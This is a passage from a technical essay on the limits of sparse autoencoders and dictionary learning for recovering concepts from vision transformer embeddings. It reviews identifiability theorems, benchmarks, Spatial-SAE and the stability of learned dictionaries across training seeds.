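Coherence also puts a limit on the spark. Suppose s atoms are dependent, and write the atom with the largest weight as a sum of the other s − 1. No weight in that sum is larger than 1 in size. The atom's inner product with itself is 1, and each term of the sum contributes at most μ, so 1 ≤ (s − 1)μ. The spark is therefore at least 1 + 1/μ, and codes are unique if

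$$k<\tfrac12\left(1+\frac1\mu\right).$$

Valentin and colleagues cite a 2007 theorem that orthogonal matching pursuit also finds the code under this condition, so this greedy search is enough.

With more atoms than dimensions, μ cannot be zero. The Welch bound gives its lowest possible value:

$$\mu\ \ge\ \sqrt{\frac{m-d}{d\,(m-1)}} .$$

For 32,000 atoms in 768 dimensions, μ is at least about 0.036, so the guarantee covers at most k = 14. Real dictionaries are unlikely to have a μ that low. Among 32,000 random directions, the closest pair would have a cosine of about 0.2, which limits the guarantee to k = 2.

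| Atoms per embedding | Coherence must be below | With 32,000 atoms in 768 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Satisfied unless two atoms lie on the same line |
| 2 | 0.333 | Random directions are good enough |
| 8 | 0.067 | The Welch bound allows it |
| 14 | 0.037 | The Welch bound only just allows it |
| 32 | 0.016 | Impossible |

If m is much larger than d, the bound is roughly 1/√d, so making embeddings four times as long allows only about twice as many concepts per embedding.

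Learned dictionaries are far from these values. Fel and colleagues measured coherences from 0.56 for a JumpReLU SAE to 0.97 for a relaxed archetypal SAE, using 2,000 atoms on DINOv2. A coherence of a third or more limits the guarantee to one atom per embedding (k = 1), but researchers typically use 8 to 32. Valentin and colleagues found that K-SVD also produces highly coherent dictionaries by default.

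The measured values mean that this proof doesn't apply to the codes people actually use, but recovery may still succeed because the condition is sufficient, not necessary. A single pair of atoms determines μ. If two atoms out of 2,000 are nearly identical, μ is close to 1, but an embedding that uses neither of them may still have a unique code. Some high values may also have a harmless cause. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) notes that SAEs often contain pairs of atoms that point in nearly opposite directions, because non-negative weights cannot express a negative amount. Such a pair has an absolute cosine near 1 even if the two atoms are never active together. Valentin and colleagues call coherence a "blunt instrument" for this sort of reason.

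### Learning the dictionary as well

When the dictionary is also unknown and the weights and noise are Gaussian, the number of embeddings needed to recover the atoms grows at least with the square of the number of atoms and in inverse proportion to the signal-to-noise ratio. Valentin and colleagues cite this lower bound, which Jung and others proved in 2016.

A rough count shows where the square comes from. Each embedding uses k of the m atoms, so n embeddings contain each atom about nk/m times. Averaging over these appearances leaves a squared error in each atom proportional to m/(nk). Over all m atoms the total is proportional to m²/(nk), so keeping it fixed requires n to grow with m². Going from 512 atoms to 32,000 multiplies the requirement by about 3,900. (If the error per atom is what has to stay fixed, the same count gives growth in proportion to m.)

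The count also assumes that all atoms are equally common. A concept present in one of every 100,000 images would appear in only about 13 of ImageNet's 1.3 million. The noise includes everything a sparse sum leaves out, so a poor fit increases the amount of data needed.

Nelson and colleagues proved an identifiability theorem for SAEs that uses a finer condition than coherence, the restricted isometry property:

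$$(1-\delta)\|z\|^2\ \le\ \|Dz\|^2\ \le\ (1+\delta)\|z\|^2 .$$

If this holds when z is the difference between two codes, and δ is below 1, clearly different codes cannot produce nearly the same embedding. The classical version has to hold for every possible combination of atoms. Nelson and colleagues require it only for the atoms active in any two embeddings that actually occur. Their theorem compares two separately trained SAEs and has four assumptions:

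- Both SAEs reconstruct almost every embedding with an error of at most ε.
- Both satisfy the restricted isometry condition at level δ.
- Atoms occur in varied combinations. Any atom can be the only one that two embeddings share, and any two atoms can occur in embeddings that share none.
- For each combination that occurs, the weights vary over a whole region instead of a few fixed values.

The two dictionaries and their codes then agree up to order and sign, and the remaining difference shrinks to zero as ε does.

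These assumptions are still demanding. The third one means that any two atoms eventually appear in some pair of embeddings, so δ must be at least μ. With a coherence μ of 0.97, the lower factor 1 − δ is at most 0.03, so the guarantee is weak. Nelson and colleagues measured an average version of the condition on real dictionaries, and a good average doesn't rule out bad combinations of atoms. The error also isn't close to zero. Their TopK SAE on DINOv2 patch tokens had a squared error of 0.217, with tokens scaled to length one.

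Nelson and colleagues define identifiability as agreement between runs. If two runs learn different dictionaries, at least one has failed to recover the true dictionary, but two runs can also learn the same wrong atoms. A stable dictionary also doesn't guarantee unique codes. In a second theorem, they construct a dictionary for which any SAE encoder has an equally accurate alternative that activates different atoms for some inputs.

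*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) requires the SAE's code to equal the true strengths of the concepts, which is a stricter condition than agreement. It assumes that the concepts are independent, that no two concept directions have a positive inner product, and that the SAE has no offsets and uses the same weights for encoding and decoding. As the chance of any concept being active approaches zero, the true directions become the unique best solution. In that limit an embedding almost never contains two concepts, so this is in effect another guarantee for k = 1. The assumption about directions also cannot hold for large dictionaries, because at most 2d directions in d dimensions can satisfy it. In 768 dimensions the maximum is 1,536, far too few for a dictionary of 32,000 atoms.

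Other theorems use different assumptions. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) covers the case where the number of features is unknown. It requires, among other things, a limit on the number of features in each data point and at least as many data points as features. It identifies the smallest set of features that fits, though people might prefer a larger one. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) analyses an approximate loss that is valid when features are sparse enough. Dorrell (2026) states in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* that only the true features minimise that loss. Training can still miss them, because gradient descent can stop at a local minimum.

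### What a one-pass encoder loses

An SAE can have the right atoms and still compute the wrong codes. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that an encoder made of one matrix multiplication and a nonlinearity cannot recover all codes with up to K non-zero weights, for any K of at least 2, even when iterative methods can. They call this shortfall the amortisation gap. The matrix multiplication turns an embedding of length d into m numbers, but these numbers can vary in only d independent ways. The true codes spread over all m dimensions, and one nonlinear step cannot recover every code from those numbers.

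An example from Cui and colleagues shows the difference between information lost in the embedding and information lost by the encoder. Three concepts share two dimensions, with directions 120 degrees apart, and an embedding contains them at strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The three directions add up to zero, so subtracting 0.3 from every strength leaves the embedding unchanged. The code (0.4, 0.2, 0) is therefore exact and sparser than the true strengths, and no method that looks for the sparsest code would return the true strengths. A one-pass encoder with the correct atoms returns (0.3, 0, 0), which misses the second concept as well as the third and doesn't reconstruct the embedding.

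In small synthetic tests, with 16 atoms in 8 dimensions and 3 active at a time, O'Neill and colleagues found that codes from iterative sparse coding correlated with the true codes over 10% better than codes from an SAE did. The gap was larger with 1,000 atoms in 200 dimensions. They did not test TopK or JumpReLU encoders, and their atoms activated independently of one another, unlike real concepts.

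Nelson and colleagues used synthetic data with 4,096 random atoms in 768 dimensions to isolate the encoder's effect on agreement between runs. They trained one-pass SAEs that allowed negative weights, then matched atoms across runs. For the same input, the sets of active atoms in different runs overlapped by 49%. The overlap was 91% when they kept the learned dictionaries but computed the codes with orthogonal matching pursuit. It was 99.7% for SAEs trained with a five-step encoder.

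On patch tokens from DINOv2-B, by contrast, replacing the one-pass encoder with a five-step one reduced the error from 0.237 to 0.191, but the overlap between runs fell from 58% to 36%. Nelson and colleagues attribute this to optimisation difficulties. Another possibility is that real tokens are only approximately sparse sums, in which case a more powerful encoder may have more ways to fit the remainder.

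This bears on the worry that iterative methods are "too strong" and find features the model cannot use. O'Neill and colleagues reply that a transformer computes its embeddings over many layers, so there is no reason to insist on reading them in one step. That is a fair point about how embeddings are produced, but the worry is about what later layers can read from them, which neither the theorem nor the synthetic tests address.

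### When merging concepts is cheaper

So far the true atoms were at least among the best solutions. They may not be, because reconstruction error and sparsity don't measure whether an atom stands for one concept. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, treat this as a third quantity. The rate is the average number of active atoms, the distortion is the average squared error, and the polysemanticity is

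$$P=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big(1-\max_{\ell}\, c_{i\ell}^2\Big),$$

where c_iℓ is the cosine between atom i and true concept ℓ. P is zero if every atom lines up with a true concept. An atom halfway between two perpendicular concepts contributes 0.5 to the sum.

Their first theorem is that a stricter limit on P can never improve the best achievable rate at a given distortion, or the best distortion at a given rate. This holds for any added restriction, because shrinking the set of permitted SAEs cannot introduce a better one, so the theorem is less informative than it sounds. They also calculate when merging two concepts is beneficial, which is more useful.

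Suppose 40% of images show a car and a road, 5% a car alone, 5% a road alone, 30% a dog and 20% none of these. The three concepts have perpendicular directions and strength 1, and the dictionary can hold two atoms.

| Atoms | Average squared error | Average active atoms |
|---|---|---|
| Car; road | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Road; dog | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Car and road merged; dog | 0.10 | 0.70 |

The merged dictionary is better on both counts. Two separate atoms cost two units of rate whenever a car and a road appear together, and the merged atom costs one. In general, for concepts i, j and k, replacing an atom for j with a merged atom for i and j reduces the error if

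$$p_{ij}+p_{ijk}>p_j+p_{jk},$$

where each p is the probability that exactly the listed concepts are present. In words, merging pays if j appears with i more often than without it. Mencattini and colleagues point out that this doesn't require the concepts to be correlated. Two unrelated concepts that each appear in 80% of images appear together in 64%, while either one appears without the other in only 16%.

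The calculation uses a simple model which assumes that concepts are perpendicular and either present or absent, that atoms are plain sums of concepts, and that the dictionary has fewer atoms than there are concepts. Nobody knows whether the last assumption holds for a 32,000-atom dictionary for DINOv2. But adding atoms doesn't remove the incentive to merge concepts if k is small. With k = 1 and a separate atom for each of the three concepts, the dictionary still misses either the car or the road in 40% of images. Replacing the road atom with a merged car-and-road atom reduces the failures to the 5% of images that show a road alone.

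Mencattini and colleagues also used the trade-off to check nine metrics for language-model SAEs, and found that none clearly followed it. A metric based on a language model's judgement ranked 89% of the comparable pairs of TopK SAEs in the wrong order. I would not discard the metric for this reason alone.

The theorem concerns the lowest polysemanticity achievable within a given budget. Ordinary training doesn't minimise polysemanticity, so individual SAEs need not follow the trend even if the metric is accurate.

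### How specific atoms absorb general ones

Hierarchies create a similar problem. Suppose "dog" and "labrador" have perpendicular directions, and a picture of a labrador contains both at strength 1. Separate atoms rebuild the embedding with two weights that add up to 2, while one atom pointing halfway between them needs a single weight of about 1.41. The single atom therefore lowers the sparsity penalty, whether the loss counts active atoms or adds up their weights. The "dog" atom then activates on other dogs but not on labradors, which researchers call absorption. If every breed gets its own atom and the general one disappears, they call it feature splitting.

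Dorrell derived conditions that every optimal dictionary must meet when the loss has an L1 penalty and weights cannot be negative. Under these conditions, no atom is active only when another particular atom is. Every labrador is a dog, so an optimal dictionary cannot contain both a "dog" and a "labrador" atom, whatever the angle between their directions, unless the two directions are identical. If the dictionary leaves out the "labrador" atom, the optimal "dog" atom tilts towards the labrador direction.

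Dorrell tested the theory on about 14 million pairs of atoms in an SAE for the language model GPT-2 and found no violations on the kind of text used for training, but some on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. The conditions apply to ideal dictionary learning with an L1 penalty, so TopK and Matryoshka SAEs may behave differently. Still, a dictionary without a general "dog" atom is poor evidence that the model has no general concept of a dog, since the loss would remove that atom even if the model had the concept.

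Splitting doesn't naturally stop at the level of human concepts as the dictionary grows. If an embedding uses two atoms, a new atom pointing straight at it can rebuild it with a smaller total weight. Dorrell shows that, with enough atoms, an optimal dictionary has one atom for each ray of data, meaning each direction from the learned offset in which embeddings lie. Splitting stops earlier only where the remaining error is below a threshold set by the penalty. Data along a single line has at most two rays, in opposite directions, which also explains the pairs of opposed atoms in SAEs.

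### The geometry each SAE presupposes

The choice of encoder adds assumptions about how the model arranges concepts. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana et al., 2025) derives these from the region of embedding space where each atom is active. For ReLU and JumpReLU, that region is a half-space, everything on one side of a flat boundary. An atom can therefore respond to just one concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from all the others. TopK keeps only the most strongly activated atoms, which produces pyramid-shaped regions and suits concepts that differ in angle. Because it keeps the same number of atoms for every embedding, it also assumes that all concepts have the same number of dimensions.

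Hindupur and colleagues tested this with artificial clusters of points, each standing for a concept. In two dimensions, ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs had atoms that identified a linearly separable cluster with a perfect F1 score of 1. F1 combines the share of an atom's activations that fall in the cluster with the share of the cluster that the atom covers. On a cluster that no flat boundary could separate, their best score was about 0.5. A second test used five clusters with between 6 and 126 dimensions. TopK SAEs explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded the cluster's dimension.

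They also designed an encoder called SpaDE, which compares an embedding's distances to a set of learned points and lets the number of active atoms vary. On DINOv2 embeddings of ten ImageNet classes, with 200 atoms, SpaDE's atoms matched single classes best, with perfect scores for four classes, including tench and French horn. This supports the claim that the encoder affects which concepts an SAE can find. It is weaker evidence that SpaDE finds the model's own concepts, because the test counted each class as a concept and the classes were mutually exclusive, whereas superposition involves concepts that occur together and add up. SpaDE itself assumes that distance separates concepts.

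All these encoders share some assumptions. For instance, Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* that the usual SAE loss treats the patches of an image as independent, although neighbouring patches often show the same object.

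## Tests where the true concepts are known

The theorems on recovering a dictionary depend on conditions that nobody can check in a trained vision transformer, because nobody knows its true concepts. Some researchers therefore run experiments in which they know the answer beforehand. They put chosen objects in the images, compare atoms with directions that a classifier uses, or generate artificial embeddings from invented concepts. The last method gives the most certain answer, but its data are the least like a real model's embeddings.

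### Collages of known objects

Fel and colleagues built twelve sets of images for a test they call the soft identifiability benchmark. Each set has a theme, such as gems, birds or cocktails, and a pool of 9 to 20 objects made with the image generator Midjourney. A program combined four objects at a time into collages, 2,000 for training and 2,000 for testing. A vision model turned each collage into a single pooled embedding. Each dictionary learning method then learned as many atoms as there were objects in the pool.

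If a method separates the objects, each object should have an atom that is active when the object is in the collage and inactive otherwise. The score for object j is

$$\text{Accuracy}_j=\max_{i,\lambda}\ P\big((x_i>\lambda)=y_j\big),$$

where x_i is the weight of atom i, λ is a threshold, and y_j records whether the object is present. The labels thus select the best atom and the best threshold for each object. On DINOv2, TopK SAEs averaged 0.81 and archetypal SAEs, whose atoms are averages of real embeddings, averaged 0.95. The results for SigLIP, a ResNet and a supervised vision transformer (ViT) were similar.

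Most of an accuracy of 0.81 can be reached without detecting any objects. If a collage shows four different objects from a pool of c, any given object is absent from a fraction 1 − 4/c of the collages. Always answering "absent" is therefore right 5/9 = 0.56 of the time for a pool of 9, and 16/20 = 0.80 of the time for a pool of 20. Any atom gives this constant answer if its threshold is high enough, so even a useless dictionary reaches these accuracies.

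The published scores also put an upper limit on this baseline. No method can score below it, so on each of the twelve sets it is at most the lowest score that any method reached with any model. Those lowest scores average 0.76. If the true baseline is close to that, the TopK SAE removes only about 23% of the errors that the constant answer makes, and the archetypal SAE removes about 79%. Ordinary PCA, which doesn't look for sparse codes, scored 0.80 on DINOv2, and one of the relaxed forms of NMF scored 0.83, slightly above TopK.

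The themes are also hard to compare because their baselines differ. The lowest scores were 0.61 for flowers and 0.81 for gems. The TopK SAE scored 0.77 on flowers and 0.85 on gems, so relative to those lowest scores it removed about 42% of the errors on flowers and 21% on gems.

The benchmark supports archetypal SAEs but gives very little support to TopK SAEs. It is less clear how far this extends to ordinary use, because a dictionary of at most 20 atoms for embeddings of length 768 doesn't need superposition, while the dictionaries people interpret in practice have thousands of atoms. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* makes the related criticism that synthetic scenes in general lack the visual richness needed to evaluate larger SAEs. The experimenters also know only which objects are in the picture. DINOv2 may represent a collage partly by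 its layout or colours, and a method that uses an atom for one of those loses accuracy even if the atom is faithful to the model.

### A classifier's class directions

In a second test, the plausibility benchmark, Fel and colleagues used directions inside the model as the standard. The last layer of an image classifier has a weight vector v for each class, and the inner product of v with an embedding gives that class's score. For each of the c classes, they found the atom closest to v and averaged the results:

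$$\text{Plausibility}=\frac{1}{c}\sum_{i}\max_j\ v_i^\top d_j .$$

If every class direction has an atom pointing exactly the same way, the result is 1. For the ViT, the scores were as follows.

| Dictionary | 512 atoms | 4,000 atoms | 32,000 atoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| Archetypal SAE | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.50 |

Scores rise from left to right partly by chance, because larger dictionaries give each class more atoms to match. If the ViT's embeddings have 768 dimensions, random atoms would score about 0.11 with 512 atoms and 0.15 with 32,000. The smallest TopK dictionary is therefore barely better than random, while the largest is clearly better. An atom with a cosine of 0.29 accounts for only about 9% of a class direction's squared length, and one with a cosine of 0.50 accounts for 25%.

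The relaxed version lets each atom move a limited distance from an average of real embeddings. The 0.50 comes from the loosest limit that Fel and colleagues tried, and tighter limits gave between 0.37 and 0.41. Keeping atoms close to the data therefore helps, but the tightest limit does not give the best result.

Class directions are an attractive standard because the classifier uses them to compute the class scores. An atom perpendicular to all of them has no direct effect on those scores. But even the right dictionary might score well below 1.

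One problem is that the best direction for reading a concept can differ from the direction that stores it. Suppose a model stores "cat" along (1, 0) and "sofa" along (0.6, 0.8), and that the two often appear together. To detect cats without responding to sofas, a classifier should use (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to the sofa direction. Its cosine with the true cat direction is 0.8, so a dictionary with exactly the right atoms would score 0.8 on this class. The correct dictionary's score falls as the stored directions overlap more.

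Class directions are also not unique. A classifier's probabilities normally depend only on the differences between its class scores, so adding the same vector to the weights of every class changes the cosines between the class directions and the atoms without changing any prediction.

A class can also contain several concepts. Fel and colleagues show that their relaxed archetypal SAE learned separate DINOv2 atoms for a rabbit's ears, body, face and paws, which they count as an advantage. If a classifier's "rabbit" direction were an equal sum of four such atoms, all perpendicular, each would have a cosine of 0.5 with it. A dictionary with a single "rabbit" atom in that direction would score 1, twice as high, although we would learn less from it about how the model recognises rabbits.

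The comparison between methods may also favour archetypal SAEs for a reason unrelated to concepts. Training a classifier pushes the embeddings of each class towards that class's weight vector, so an average of real embeddings tends to point roughly in a class direction. I read the low TopK score as a reason for concern about those atoms, not as proof that they are wrong. The test covered only the ViT, a ResNet and a ConvNeXt, so it gives no direct evidence about DINOv2, which learned without class labels.

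### Why the usual loss ignores neighbours

The first test used one embedding per collage, so it did not take the layout within each collage into account. Patch tokens are arranged on a grid, and Mencattini and colleagues argue that treating neighbouring patches as independent splits a single concept across several atoms. For example, one atom for "grass" covers part of a lawn and other atoms cover the rest, so each atom's heatmap has holes.

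Their argument starts from the form of the loss. For patches with embeddings y_i and codes x_i, the usual loss is

$$\sum_i \Big(\|y_i-Dx_i\|^2+\lambda R(x_i)\Big),$$

where R is a sparsity penalty. Now shuffle the finished patch tokens of an image like the pieces of a jigsaw, and shuffle their codes in the same way. Every term stays the same and only the order of the sum changes, so the loss is identical. An atom that covers a connected lawn therefore costs exactly as much as one that covers the same number of scattered patches, provided that sparsity and reconstruction are equal.

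Minimising this loss is equivalent to finding the most probable codes, assuming Gaussian noise and a prior under which the codes of different patches are independent. TopK and JumpReLU enforce sparsity differently, but they don't link neighbouring patches either.

Patch embeddings in DINOv2 are not independent of each other. Mencattini and colleagues found that a patch's neighbours predict its embedding better than the same number of random patches from the same image. Nearby patches also had more similar embeddings than distant ones, from the first layer to the last.

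The permutation argument shows only that the loss doesn't discourage fragments, not that ordinary SAEs must fragment concepts. Self-attention has already mixed context into every token, and neighbouring tokens with similar embeddings will often get similar codes regardless of the prior. Experiments are needed to determine whether fragments are common and whether discouraging them gives better atoms.

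### Spatial-SAE

Mencattini and colleagues' alternative splits the code of each patch into two parts, s_i + r_i. The smooth part, s, describes content that a patch shares with its neighbours, such as a wall. The local part, r, describes departures from it, such as a thin pole in front of the wall. Writing i ~ j for neighbouring patches, the Spatial-SAE loss for one image is

$$\begin{aligned}&\sum_i\Big(\tfrac12\|y_i-D(s_i+r_i)\|^2+\lambda_S\|s_i\|_1+\lambda_R\|r_i\|_1\Big)\\&+\frac{\mu}{2}\Big[\sum_{i\sim j}\|s_i-s_j\|^2+\kappa\sum_i\|r_i\|^2-\sum_{i\sim j}\|r_i-r_j\|^2\Big].\end{aligned}$$

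The first line is the usual combination of reconstruction error and sparsity. The second raises the loss when the smooth codes of neighbours differ and lowers it when their local codes differ. Without the term containing κ, training could make the loss arbitrarily negative by enlarging the local codes. κ is just large enough to prevent this.

For a row of four patches, κ is about 3.4. An atom in the smooth part with weights 1, 1, 0, 0 adds 1 to the bracket. With weights 1, 0, 1, 0 it adds 3, so a connected region now has a smaller penalty than a scattered one. An atom with weights 0, 1, 0, 0 adds 2 in the smooth part but only 1.4 in the local part, so an isolated detail has a smaller penalty in the local part. The connected pair would add 5.8 there.

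This split isn't given for real embeddings, so the encoder has to estimate it. For each patch, an attention step predicts the smooth code from the surrounding patches, without using the patch itself. The decoder turns this prediction into an embedding, and a second encoder encodes the remainder. Each atom belongs to either the smooth or the local part. In the final TopK model for DINOv2, 14 of the 16 active atoms per patch were smooth and two were local.

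### Results on invented concepts

For the synthetic test, Mencattini and colleagues drew 256 random concept directions in 32 dimensions and placed concepts on a 16 by 16 grid. They made the smooth concepts by blurring random noise and keeping the highest values, which leaves connected blobs. The local concepts were small checkerboard patches. Each image contained nine smooth and four local concepts plus noise. They varied the smoothness, blob size and local patch size across 60 settings, and trained with five random seeds for each.

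Spatial-SAE reportedly recovered the true concepts better in 288 of 300 settings, which matches the average over four SAE types with 300 comparisons each. Recovery is measured by pairing atoms with true directions and averaging the cosines. Spatial-SAE did better on this measure in every comparison for TopK and BatchTopK, 98.7% for JumpReLU and 85.7% for ReLU. It reconstructed the embeddings less accurately in every comparison for TopK, BatchTopK and ReLU, and more accurately in every comparison for JumpReLU.

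The 288 wins overstate what the new loss achieved. In these tests, Spatial-SAE received the smooth and local parts of each embedding separately, while the ordinary SAE received only their sum. This separation is a large part of the answer, and trained vision transformers don't provide it.

Mencattini and colleagues also trained a TopK version that received the two parts but had no spatial penalty. Across 159 configurations, it beat the ordinary SAE on recovery 99% of the time. Adding the penalty improved recovery further in 96% of configurations at the weakest of three strengths, 83% at the middle one and 64% at the strongest. This second comparison is the better one for judging the penalty. It still favours the penalty, but the strength has to be chosen well, which is harder when the true concepts are unknown.

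### Results on DINOv2

On DINOv2-B, the encoder had to find the smooth and local parts itself. Mencattini and colleagues used ADE20K, a dataset of scenes in which every pixel has a label such as "wall" or "car". For each class, they found the atom whose active patches matched the labelled region with the highest F1. They divided that score by the F1 of a linear probe, a classifier trained with the labels on the same embeddings, and left out classes the probe could not detect reliably. This normalised F1 measures how much of the information available to a linear classifier one atom captures. The table gives averages over five training runs with about 16 active atoms per patch.

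| SAE type | Normalised F1, ordinary | Normalised F1, spatial | Variance explained, ordinary | Variance explained, spatial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 57.5% | 65.4% | 70.4% | 52.4% |
| BatchTopK | 55.9% | 60.3% | 69.2% | 52.4% |
| ReLU | 50.5% | 55.5% | 53.7% | 39.1% |
| JumpReLU | 52.1% | 56.7% | 52.2% | 41.4% |

The atoms matched the labels better for all four types. An automated judge also gave their heatmaps higher ratings. The settings chosen on ADE20K worked without further tuning on COCO-Stuff, another dataset with labelled regions, where normalised F1 rose by 1.4 to 7.1 points.

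The TopK version, however, lost 18 points of explained variance, leaving nearly half of the variance unexplained. Mencattini and colleagues expect some loss because merged concepts can reconstruct better than pure ones. But worse reconstruction could equally mean that the dictionary leaves out things the model represents, so it isn't by itself a sign of purer atoms.

Their results at other sparsity levels help separate these possibilities. An ordinary TopK SAE never exceeded 58.0% normalised F1, even with eight active atoms, when it explained 61.1% of the variance. A Spatial-SAE with 64 active atoms explained the same share of the variance and reached 61.0%. So some of the gain remains at equal reconstruction, but Spatial-SAE needs eight times as many active atoms. With 16 active atoms, the ordinary SAE explained 70.4% of the variance and had a normalised F1 of 57.5%. Spatial-SAE needed 256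 active atoms to explain nearly as much, and its normalised F1 was then no better, at 57.3%.

Most of the lost variance lies in fine spatial detail. The ordinary SAE's advantage in explained variance grew from 0.11 for the broadest patterns to 0.37 for the finest. Mencattini and colleagues describe these fine patterns as "where concepts do not live", which is true of most concepts labelled in ADE20K but may not be true of those DINOv2 represents. Fel and colleagues' archetypal SAE, for instance, learned an atom that is active along the edges of flower petals. The spatial penalty produces atoms shaped like regions, which score better when the test compares atoms with labelled regions.

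Some evidence suggests that the gain involves more than smoothing. With a simpler encoder and the same penalty strength, the two-part version outperformed the version that smoothed the whole code in all 14 comparisons, by an average of 6.1 points of normalised F1. When the penalty was a hundred times stronger, the version that smoothed the whole code did better.

### When the data fit the method's assumptions

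Synthetic data can show that a method works when embeddings have a certain structure, but not that a trained model's embeddings have that structure. Mencattini and colleagues made their test less circular by not drawing the data from the exact probability model behind their loss. However, the data still contain a smooth part and a local part, both made from one fixed dictionary, as Spatial-SAE assumes. Their measurements on DINOv2 support the claim that neighbouring embeddings depend on one another, but not the claim about the dictionary, because embeddings could vary smoothly across an image without being sparse sums of atoms from a fixed dictionary.

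The spatial version of JumpReLU reconstructed synthetic data better than the ordinary version in every comparison, but on DINOv2 it explained less of the variance (41.4% against 52.2%).

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated embeddings that satisfy the central assumption of the linear representation hypothesis by construction. Each embedding was a sum of about 20 out of 3,200 random concept directions in 100 dimensions. They also made the task easier by giving the SAEs the correct number of atoms and the correct sparsity. When all concepts were equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the concepts. The BatchTopK SAE had atoms with a cosine similarity above 0.8 to only 3 of the 3,200 concepts.

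Korznikov and colleagues then made some concepts much more common than others, as they are in practice. All four types explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the concepts and the others 7 to 9%, nearly all of them the most common ones. A learned dictionary can therefore explain as much variance as many researchers would accept and still miss most of the true concepts.

Concepts may be harder to recover in this experiment than in a vision transformer. With 20 concepts of strength 1 active in 100 dimensions, the false reading for an absent concept is typically about 0.45, compared with about 0.14 for 16 concepts in the 768 dimensions of DINOv2-B. The SAEs' 90% miss rate therefore may not apply to DINOv2, but the experiment shows that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee correct atoms, even if the linear representation hypothesis is true.

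Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, argue that most synthetic tests are too small and unrealistic to be meaningful. Their data include correlated concepts and hierarchies, and one standard version has 16,384 concepts. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses that version to check whether common quality scores track recovery of the true concepts. SAEs trained on the benchmark show several problems also seen in SAEs trained on language models, including good reconstruction with poor atoms. This comparison is a sensible way to tie synthetic data to real models, although data generated quite differently might reproduce the same problems.

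Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also found that SAEs using matching pursuit improved reconstruction by exploiting the overlap between directions, without learning the true concepts. This gives some support to the old worry that iterative methods are "too strong". It is also another possible explanation for the DINOv2 result of Nelson and colleagues, in which a stronger encoder reduced the error but made separate training runs agree less.

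Experimenters can also build test data from concepts that no single atom can represent. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes data made from 48 shapes, including circles, spheres, Möbius strips and helices, each placed in its own randomly oriented subspace. An embedding is the sum of one point from each of a few shapes. No single direction is the correct atom for a circle, so the experiment measures whether a group of atoms captures the circle's subspace. TopK SAEs did this best at an intermediate sparsity. At other levels, further analysis of the trained SAE could still recover the shapes. A TopK SAE returns a list of atoms whether the underlying concepts are single directions or curved shapes, so the list alone doesn't show which of the two a vision transformer uses.

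## Whether repeated training finds the same atoms

A dictionary can also be tested without known concepts by training it again with a different seed and checking whether the same atoms appear. The seed is the number used to generate the SAE's random starting weights. The vision transformer and the images stay the same, so if an atom appears with one seed but not another, something other than the transformer determined its direction.

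An atom that appears in only one training run is a poor candidate for one of the model's own units. If an engineer finds an atom for haze in an aircraft landing model but a second run produces no such atom, the engineer cannot treat either dictionary as a list of what the model represents. The haze atom may still correspond to a real concept. If a model had 20,000 concepts and the dictionary had room for 2,000, two runs could each find 2,000 genuine concepts and have only a few in common. Nor does recurrence show that an atom is correct, because every run uses the same training objective, which favors merging concepts that often occur together.

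### Measuring agreement between runs

The order of the atoms in a dictionary is arbitrary, so a comparison has to pair them first. Fel and colleagues pair each atom of one run with exactly one atom of the other, in whichever way gives the highest average cosine. That average is the stability:

$$S(D,D')=\max_{\pi}\ \frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m} d_j^\top d'_{\pi(j)} ,$$

where π is the pairing. A standard method called the Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing without trying them all. Identical dictionaries score 1. Unrelated ones score slightly above 0, because the pairing takes advantage of chance similarities. For 2,000 random directions in 768 dimensions, the result is about 0.12.

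Fel and colleagues trained dictionaries of 2,000 atoms on DINOv2, running each method four times and changing only the seed. They also included two relaxed forms of NMF.

| Method | Stability | Variance explained | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | 0.54 | 89.5% | 142 |
| JumpReLU SAE | 0.54 | 89.9% | 128 |
| SAE with L1 penalty | 0.71 | 83.9% | 87 |
| Semi-NMF | 0.93 | 67.4% | 5.4 |
| Convex NMF | 0.93 | 55.5% | 6.7 |
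| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 0.93 | 89.3% | 5.9 |

The TopK and relaxed archetypal SAEs reconstruct the embeddings almost equally well, but their stability is very different.

Stability is an average, so a value of about 0.5 is not enough to support Fel and colleagues' interpretation that, to a first approximation, half the concepts remain and the other half are new. Stability would be slightly above 0.5 if 1,000 atoms reappeared exactly and another 1,000 had no counterpart. But it would be 0.5 if every atom had a cosine of 0.5 with its partner, even though none had reappeared.

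This could happen in four dimensions, for example, if one run finds the atoms (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0) and so on, and the other finds four perpendicular atoms whose entries are all ½ or −½. Every atom then has an absolute cosine of 0.5 with every atom of the other run, although both dictionaries span the same space. Telling these cases apart requires the whole distribution of cosines. Fel and colleagues give one example from this distribution, an atom important for rabbits that has a cosine of only 0.58 with its counterpart in another run. The other run therefore neither closely reproduced the atom nor replaced it with a perpendicular one.

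### The archetypal constraint

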